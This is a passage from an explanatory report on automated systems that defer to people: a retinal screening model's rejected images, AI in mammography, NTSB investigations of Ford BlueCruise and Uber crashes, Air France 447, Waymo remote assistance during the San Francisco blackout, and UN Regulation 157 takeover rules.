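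Google developed a model that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Nurses in Thailand already took such photographs and emailed the ones that looked normal to an ophthalmologist, who typically replied within one to two weeks. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics there to see how the model fitted into this work. Patients could have a result the same day if the model accepted their photograph, but a refusal meant they had to make another journey.

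The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to a report on the study in *MIT Technology Review* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so many of their photographs were unlike the training images. Rejecting these was a reasonable way to avoid errors that no one would notice.

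The harm came after the system refused a photograph, when staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a refused photograph showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections added to the delay, and one nurse said that only ten patients had been screened in the first two hours of a morning.

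An ophthalmologist may still be able to read a photograph that is too dark for the model. The clinics already had a way to send photographs to an ophthalmologist, so when the model refused a photograph, they could have sent it there first and sent the patient only if the ophthalmologist could not read it either. Patients whose photographs were refused would have waited a week or two, as they did before, but many might have avoided the journey.

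*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* is a later study of the system at nine Thai primary care sites. The system correctly cleared about 95 per cent of patients who did not need a referral, about the same share as specialists. However, the study left out patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, so it is a weaker test of the problems refusals cause.

Other countries have studied or adopted schemes that send images to human graders. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes in which software replaced the first human grader. People then assessed every image the software marked positive and a random 10 per cent of those it marked negative. This referral rule is based on risk, but the random sample can also reveal silent failures, including those caused by a new camera. In Scotland, a replay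 of 11 years of screening suggested that software could detect 96.6 per cent of observable disease while leaving about 44 per cent of episodes for people to grade.

### What a referral costs when specialists are scarce

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the time that Norway's 16 breast centres would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. It assumes one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman, so a false alarm that ends in a recall takes as much of a radiologist's time as 60 readings.

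The table combines their estimates for reading with those for different recall rates, in person-years of radiologists' work.

| Arrangement | Reading | Consensus meetings | Recalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, 3.2% of women recalled | 6.5 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| One radiologist and AI, 3.2% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| One radiologist and AI, 5.5% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 17.0 |

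On these figures, the saving disappears once the recall rate reaches about 4.9 per cent. In the live trials, any increase in recalls was much smaller. In MASAI, recalls were 8 per cent higher in the AI group, which could be due to chance. The same rise in Norway would take the recall rate from 3.2 to about 3.5 per cent and add half a person-year of work, against a saving of more than three. The measured median reading time was only 25 seconds, so the one-minute allowance probably overstates the saving. Even with that allowance, the saving is only 4.5 per cent of the radiologists' total working time, because reading mammograms is a small part of their job.

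A false alarm takes much less staff time if a specialist can dismiss it from the image. The recorded times for Aberdeen's 1,345 reviews add up to at most about 18 hours, or 54 hours of staff time if three people attended each one. At Norway's rate of an hour per recall, the 55 recalls would take 55 hours, about as long as all the reviews together. Reviews and recalls combined would take at most about ten hours of specialist time for each additional cancer found. That may well be worthwhile, but the screening service has to take those hours from other patients or hire more staff.

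Specialists' time is scarcer in Thailand, which has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. If everyone with diabetes were screened each year and the model rejected the photographs of a fifth of them, 900,000 people a year would need to see a specialist, or 600 per ophthalmologist. Better lighting, second photographs and remote reading would prevent some of those visits. The remaining patients would compete for appointments against people whose photographs had already shown disease.

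## Accident investigations of control returned too late or not at all

In the driving experiments, participants received a takeover request and usually had several seconds to act on it. Accident investigators have studied crashes in which the request came a fraction of a second before impact or never came, as well as an airliner crash that happened more than four minutes after the autopilot handed control to the crew. These accidents are few, but the vehicles carried recorders, so investigators can compare what the sensors registered with what the person was doing at the same moment.

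### No request: two Ford BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed. On mapped motorways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. The crashes killed the drivers of the three stationary cars.

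| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in roadworks |
| Time the stationary car was in clear view | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Where the driver was looking | Mostly at the central screen | Probably at a phone |
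| How the car classified the driver | Attentive | Attentive |

Both cars had alerted their drivers to look at the road, but neither gave a usable warning about the vehicle ahead. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. Radar picks up signs and bridges, and at long range the software can mistake one of these for a stopped car. Braking hard for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash, so Ford accepted that the system would miss stopped vehicles in return for fewer false alarms.

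Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but it acts only when the camera and radar together reach the highest confidence level. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that level when approaching a stationary car at motorway speed at night.

The Philadelphia car's recorder shows that the system was tracking a moving car two seconds before impact, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The system then registered nothing ahead for about a second. At 0.4 seconds before impact, with the stopped car 15 metres away, it registered a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the recorder does not show whether the driver received it. The equivalent recorder in the San Antonio car saved no data, so nobody knows whether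 that car's sensors registered the Honda in its lane.

These were silent failures. Ford knew about the weakness in general, but the car could not detect when it mattered. The car measured its own speed, so Ford could have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph, although detection below that speed still depends on the sensors. The owner's manual did not state that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

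### How the drivers passed as attentive

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds straight, the car gives an alert. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. Any glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so in principle a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never receive an alert.

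The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he watched the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but no single look was close to the limit.

He had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road, and he evidently looked up, because the alerts did not escalate. But the alert carried no information about the Honda. Drivers judge whether a car ahead has stopped largely from how fast its image grows. At a distance the image grows slowly, so a driver who glances up briefly may see the car but not realise that it is stationary. People also often miss hazards they do not expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which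 people viewed road scenes briefly and missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 scene in 100 contained one.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. The system must alert a driver who looks away for 3 seconds straight or for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the 10-second limit. But he had already received two alerts and gone back to the screen each time, so a third might not have helped much unless the car had also slowed down.

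In Philadelphia, the software classified the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A monitoring camera picture taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera points at the driver's face, so its picture leaves out anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The driver's eyes also point in nearly the same direction whether looking at the phone or the road. The NTSB could not examine the driver's phone, so it describes her use of it as likely.

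### Alcohol, speed and braking

Phone use was one of several causes in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Cannabis may have impaired her further. She was also driving 27 mph over the limit. At the 45 mph limit, the stopped car would have been in clear view for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5, and the automatic braking would have been more likely to help.

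BlueCruise allowed that speed. Ford's optional speed assistant reads road signs, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to 20 mph above the limit. The car's stored map still showed the 55 mph limit from before the roadworks.

A drunk driver at 72 mph might well have hit the stopped car without any automation, so the San Antonio crash is the better test of relying on the driver. The Ford driver there showed no signs of intoxication and was driving about 5 mph over the limit. The driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in a live lane, but an automated car still has to cope with such obstacles.

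Stronger automatic braking could have helped in both crashes, because it does not depend on the driver's condition. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary car ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car going 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to research it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent in an impact at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

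### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact: Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental system did all the driving in the car, a Volvo, on a mapped route while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. Unlike the Fords, this car detected the obstacle more than five seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the system's log to reconstruct what happened next.

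| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
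| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds, with a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator starts to steer |

The car lost a little speed before impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It then predicted her path from the new label alone, assuming that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

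The changing labels were evidence of an unfamiliar input, as disagreement between several models would be. A system could have responded to them by slowing down or alerting the operator, even without knowing what the object was, but Uber's software did neither.

Only 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over in that second, but the car gave no warning.

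After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. In such an emergency, the operator therefore received an alert only after the software had calculated that it could not prevent the crash.

The alert came too late for anyone to act on it. The operator had looked up about a second before impact, so she was probably reacting to seeing Herzberg, rather than the alert, when she steered. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, which is close to the average in simulator experiments. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late for most drivers.

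Braking without the delay might not have helped much either. At the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.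 The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real performance would probably have been worse.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information for an early response. It is weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar object, because Uber's engineers knew about this one when they made the revisions.

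The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. A camera recorded this, but Uber rarely checked such recordings, and nothing in the car warned her to look up. Fortune reports that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars less than five months before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

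### An unprepared crew: Air France 447

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The Airbus A330's automation followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from examples, but the disconnection still handed control back to the pilots.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation accident investigator, the BEA, covers Air France flight 447. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with less protection against pilots' errors. The captain had left the cockpit, and the two copilots at the controls then made what the BEA called "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AINonline's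 *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* the pilots never mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

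This crew had far longer to respond than any driver in the takeover experiments, and the autopilot disconnected as soon as the readings became inconsistent. The situation was fairly mild at first, with the engines working and the aircraft in level flight. The pilots needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the airspeed readings returned, which happened within about a minute. Instead, their early inputs created a second emergency, which they had to recognise at night with conflicting information.

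The copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. The aircraft also made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, as recovery required, could restart the warning.

Training might have helped with these problems, and so might a simpler automatic fallback that held the existing pitch and thrust while the crew worked out what had failed. More notice would not have solved the problems. Better probes could have prevented the handover. Airbus and Air France already knew that the old probes were deficient, and AVweb reports that work to modify the aircraft had begun two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had earlier decided not to make the change mandatory.

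### Why these reports cannot give a crash rate

Investigators can establish how an accident happened by combining recordings with physical evidence and tests. The phone test showed that the Mach-E's camera could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, a finding that holds regardless of what the Philadelphia driver was doing. But investigators cannot tell from a few severe accidents how often relying on an operator fails. Many BlueCruise drivers have presumably looked up and braked for a stopped car, and nobody investigates those journeys.

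The American crash database does not fill this gap. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use during the preceding 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35, but much of the difference may come from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla identified most of its reported incidents from data its cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

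Even with a complete count of crashes, calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven with the system on. One alternative is to compare similar cars with and without it. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, that did this for Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019. Cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than cars with only warnings and emergency braking. The systems studied were older than BlueCruise, so the result may not apply to it.

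### Driver error and design

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its findings of probable cause partly support people who blame the driver. In all three road crashes, it put the failure of the driver or operator first and listed the design or the company's practices as contributing factors. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. In San Antonio, another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the same Honda.

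The San Antonio driver and Uber's operator both knew that they were supposed to watch the road, so ignorance doesn't explain much either. The driver had bought his car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood the system. The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the Tempe route 73 times under automation.

But their knowledge also weakens the case for relying on instructions and training to keep people attentive. People monitor automation badly, as Bainbridge argued, and recent studies reviewed by the NTSB suggest that a system's design affects how badly. A survey of car owners found that the share comfortable treating a Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across three manufacturers. This comparison is not conclusive, because different brands may attract different drivers. Another study compared successive systems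 from the same manufacturer and found that drivers did more unrelated tasks when the newer system steered for longer without interruption.

The argument that drivers are at fault is convincing about individual crashes, especially Philadelphia, but it is less useful for choosing a fallback, because the designer has to plan for the drivers who will actually use the car. Ford and Uber both held back automatic braking to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to deal with whatever the car missed. That person had mostly watched the system cope without help, and was warned of the hazard too late or not at all. A designer can expect some drivers to be looking elsewhere when such a system fails, even without knowing which ones.

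In April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring count repeated short glances and tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving and to restrict speeding. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set each system's top speed according to what it can handle. Better monitoring helps only if the driver responds to the alerts, but a lower top speed gives the car more time to detect a stopped vehicle and makes any collision less severe even if the driver doesn't respond.

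## Driverless fleets that ask remote staff for help

Robotaxis have no driver to take control, so the companies that run them employ people in offices to answer the cars' requests for help. This form of expert deferral avoids the lapses of attention in the Ford and Uber crashes, because the helpers are at work and waiting for requests. But many cars share a few helpers, and in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than the staff of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could answer.

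### How remote assistance works

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. It slows or stops and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. A remote assistant looks at live video from the car's cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D model of what the car has detected. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car checks the answer against its own sensors and does all the steering and braking.

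The car also keeps working on the problem while it waits. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about this work in February 2026, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. Motional's robotaxis stop and send a proposed plan with their requests, so the assistant may only have to approve the plan. About 90 per cent of Motional's requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share has fallen to about 6 per cent as the cars have become better at changing lanes to get around them.

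In remote driving, unlike remote advice, a person steers and brakes the car over a network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 100 km/h covers about 8 metres in that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Such delays would be uncomfortably close to the limit for someone steering, but they make little difference when staff are advising a stationary car.

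Most of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

The line between advising and driving is open to dispute. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't have full control.

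One incident supports his view. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, although all seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. Rejecting a wrong answer about whether a traffic rule applies is much harder, because the car requested help when its software could not determine the answer.

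In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them were in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco blackout

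On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1.09 pm and peaked two hours later. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

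This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above their usual volume from about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions in already heavy traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

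Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* emphasises that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings evidently went well, but one car waiting in a junction can hold up all the traffic behind it, including ambulances.

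The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the local transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

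Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders also had a queue. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called it 31 times, and that one member of staff spent 53 minutes on hold. State law requires an answer within 30 seconds, according to Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing.

Waymo's lawyer explained the backlog by saying that early in its deployment, the company had biased its cars towards asking for confirmation, and that this had worked in smaller outages (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026).

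Chow's rule shows why the same setting later caused trouble. When an answer takes a few seconds, a car should ask even if it is nearly certain that it can go. When an answer takes many minutes and the car is blocking a junction, asking does much more harm, so the car should ask only if it has serious doubts. Waymo's cars apparently kept asking as if answers still took seconds.

### How the queue grows

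Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has eight remote helpers, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. One helper can answer 120 questions an hour, so eight can answer 960.

On a normal day, the cars send 500 questions an hour for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch. If the questions arrive at random, more than nine in ten go straight to a free helper, and the average wait is about half a second.

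Then the power fails, and each car needs help with a dark traffic signal after every 5 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for a helper, the fleet would send almost 11,000 questions an hour. The helpers can still answer only 960, so each car gets an answer once every 1,000/960 hours, or 62.5 minutes, on average. It drives for 5 of those minutes, spends half a minute with a helper and waits for the other 57. At any moment, about 912 cars are waiting and 80 are driving.

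At first the fleet sends 200 questions a minute and the helpers answer 16, so more than half of the cars are waiting after five minutes. A manager who takes an hour to react is far too late to prevent the backlog.

| Helpers | How often each car asks | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every 2 hours or so (normal day) | Half a second |
| 8 | After every 5 minutes of driving | 57 minutes |
| 16 | After every 5 minutes of driving | 26 minutes |
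| 23 | After every 5 minutes of driving | 16 minutes |
| 8 | After every 60 minutes of driving | About 2 minutes |

With 23 helpers for 1,000 cars, which is roughly Waymo's ratio, a car would wait 16 minutes for help, which would be intolerable in a junction. Keeping the queue short would take more than 90 helpers. Reducing the number of questions would shorten waits far more than doubling the staff, because cars that asked a twelfth as often would hardly wait at all.

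A company sees few signs of this in normal demand. As a fleet grows, fluctuations in unrelated questions average out, so the company can safely employ fewer helpers per car. But a blackout affects all the cars in an area, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of cars there. Waymo's fleet grew by half in nine months, to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

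In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a support centre whose work arrives in large batches. The number of helpers in their model grows in proportion to batch size, but they still concluded that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

The batches come from a technique called look-ahead assistance. A car approaching a difficult spot simulates several versions of what might happen next and sends them to different helpers, so that an answer is ready when the car arrives. This gives the helpers more time, but in a blackout it would turn each question into several.

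### What the critics blamed

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Letting passengers finish their trips is reasonable, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips earlier.

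Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, thinks the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports this, since a fleet that causes no trouble with 50 cars may block a district once it has 1,000.

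Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal analysis that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published soon after the blackout. He suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have had to free particular cars first.

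Waymo's account suggests that the problem was the queue of requests to remote staff. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and an earthquake could cut off far more cars from remote staff.

Smith also questioned whether such cars belong at Level 4. He says Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Level 4 requires a car to reach a safe state by itself, and a car that needs an answer before it can leave a junction has not done so. Whether the law should require a better stopping place is a question for the rules on safe stops.

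According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that cannot keep a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. In the blackout, cars that still had a connection waited at junctions for an answer. A better rule would have set a time limit, after which these cars also looked for a safe place to pull over. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes such a rule for the company's driverless trucks. If a specialist does not respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

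### Asking less often

At the hearing, Sam Cooper, a programme manager for incident response at Waymo, conceded that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. By then, the company had made two changes that deal with correlated questions. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, and the cars there then cross dark junctions without asking.

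This is a far better use of a helper's time than answering the same question hundreds of times. In the invented example, one message could release most of the 912 waiting cars.

Messaging the whole fleet also spreads any mistake to every car. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The region-wide message is therefore safe only if each car can still recognise a junction that differs from the rest and request help with it.

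The changes also apply only to dark signals. Floods or earthquake damage would raise questions whose answers vary from street to street, so no single message could settle them. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads to 15 American cities.

More helpers would be useless when a car does not recognise that a situation is unusual. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it has no reason to ask for help. The November recall also covered cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had already banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.

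### Reserve staff and triage

Questions that differ from street to street still need people. A company could pay trained staff to be on call, which is easier than finding spare radiologists or ophthalmologists. It could not recruit them during the emergency, because training takes too long (about 60 days at Motional). In the invented example, the company would need more than 80 extra helpers within minutes, so even well-organized on-call staff would probably arrive after the queue had formed.

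Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also limits demand for its remote helpers. According to its letter to Markey, it monitors how busy they are and, when necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Taking cars out of service reduces demand quickly only if they are empty or near the end of a trip.

Sorting the queue by urgency would protect emergency services even if the average wait stayed the same. Suppose nine of the 912 waiting cars are blocking ambulances or fire engines. Eight helpers could answer all nine within a minute if they knew which cars to answer first. *FleetAgent* (2026) presents a system that uses short messages from the cars to identify those most likely to need an operator. Waymo told the hearing that it had also created a form of triage, but it would not disclose its ratio of helpers to cars or when it would have more capacity.

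A car may not detect that it is in the way, so emergency workers also need a fast way to reach the company. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin in March 2026 and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away by hand. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) notes that Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the car. Paramedics who need a car to move cannot count on it having sent such a request.

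### Waiting somewhere harmless

A long wait for remote help does little harm if the car is parked at the kerb. After Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, it directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. If the cars had pulled over after a minute without an answer, the staff shortage would still have stranded passengers, but more junctions would have stayed clear.

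The car has to park before traffic locks up, and it has to choose a good place. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 case in which several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather in Austin. Pulling over was sensible, but some of the cars partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that Waymo cars stuck in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Once their batteries were dead, the cars could not have moved even with an answer from remote staff.

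## Driving rules for handovers that get no response

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out, second by second, what must happen when the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't respond to a request to take over. It covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the procedure for a safe stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

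### When the car must ask

If the car knows in advance about a problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. It has to wait at least ten seconds for an answer, and should then brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds and another 96 while braking, so it must send the request at least 374 metres ahead.

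Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and loads falling from trucks count as unplanned events, and the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects one. No minimum distance applies. If unmapped roadworks come into view 150 metres ahead, a car at 100 km/h reaches them in 5.4 seconds unless it slows down. The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, but it may reach the hazard sooner.

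The car must also send a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it sends a takeover request. This check can detect a sleeping driver while driving conditions are still easy.

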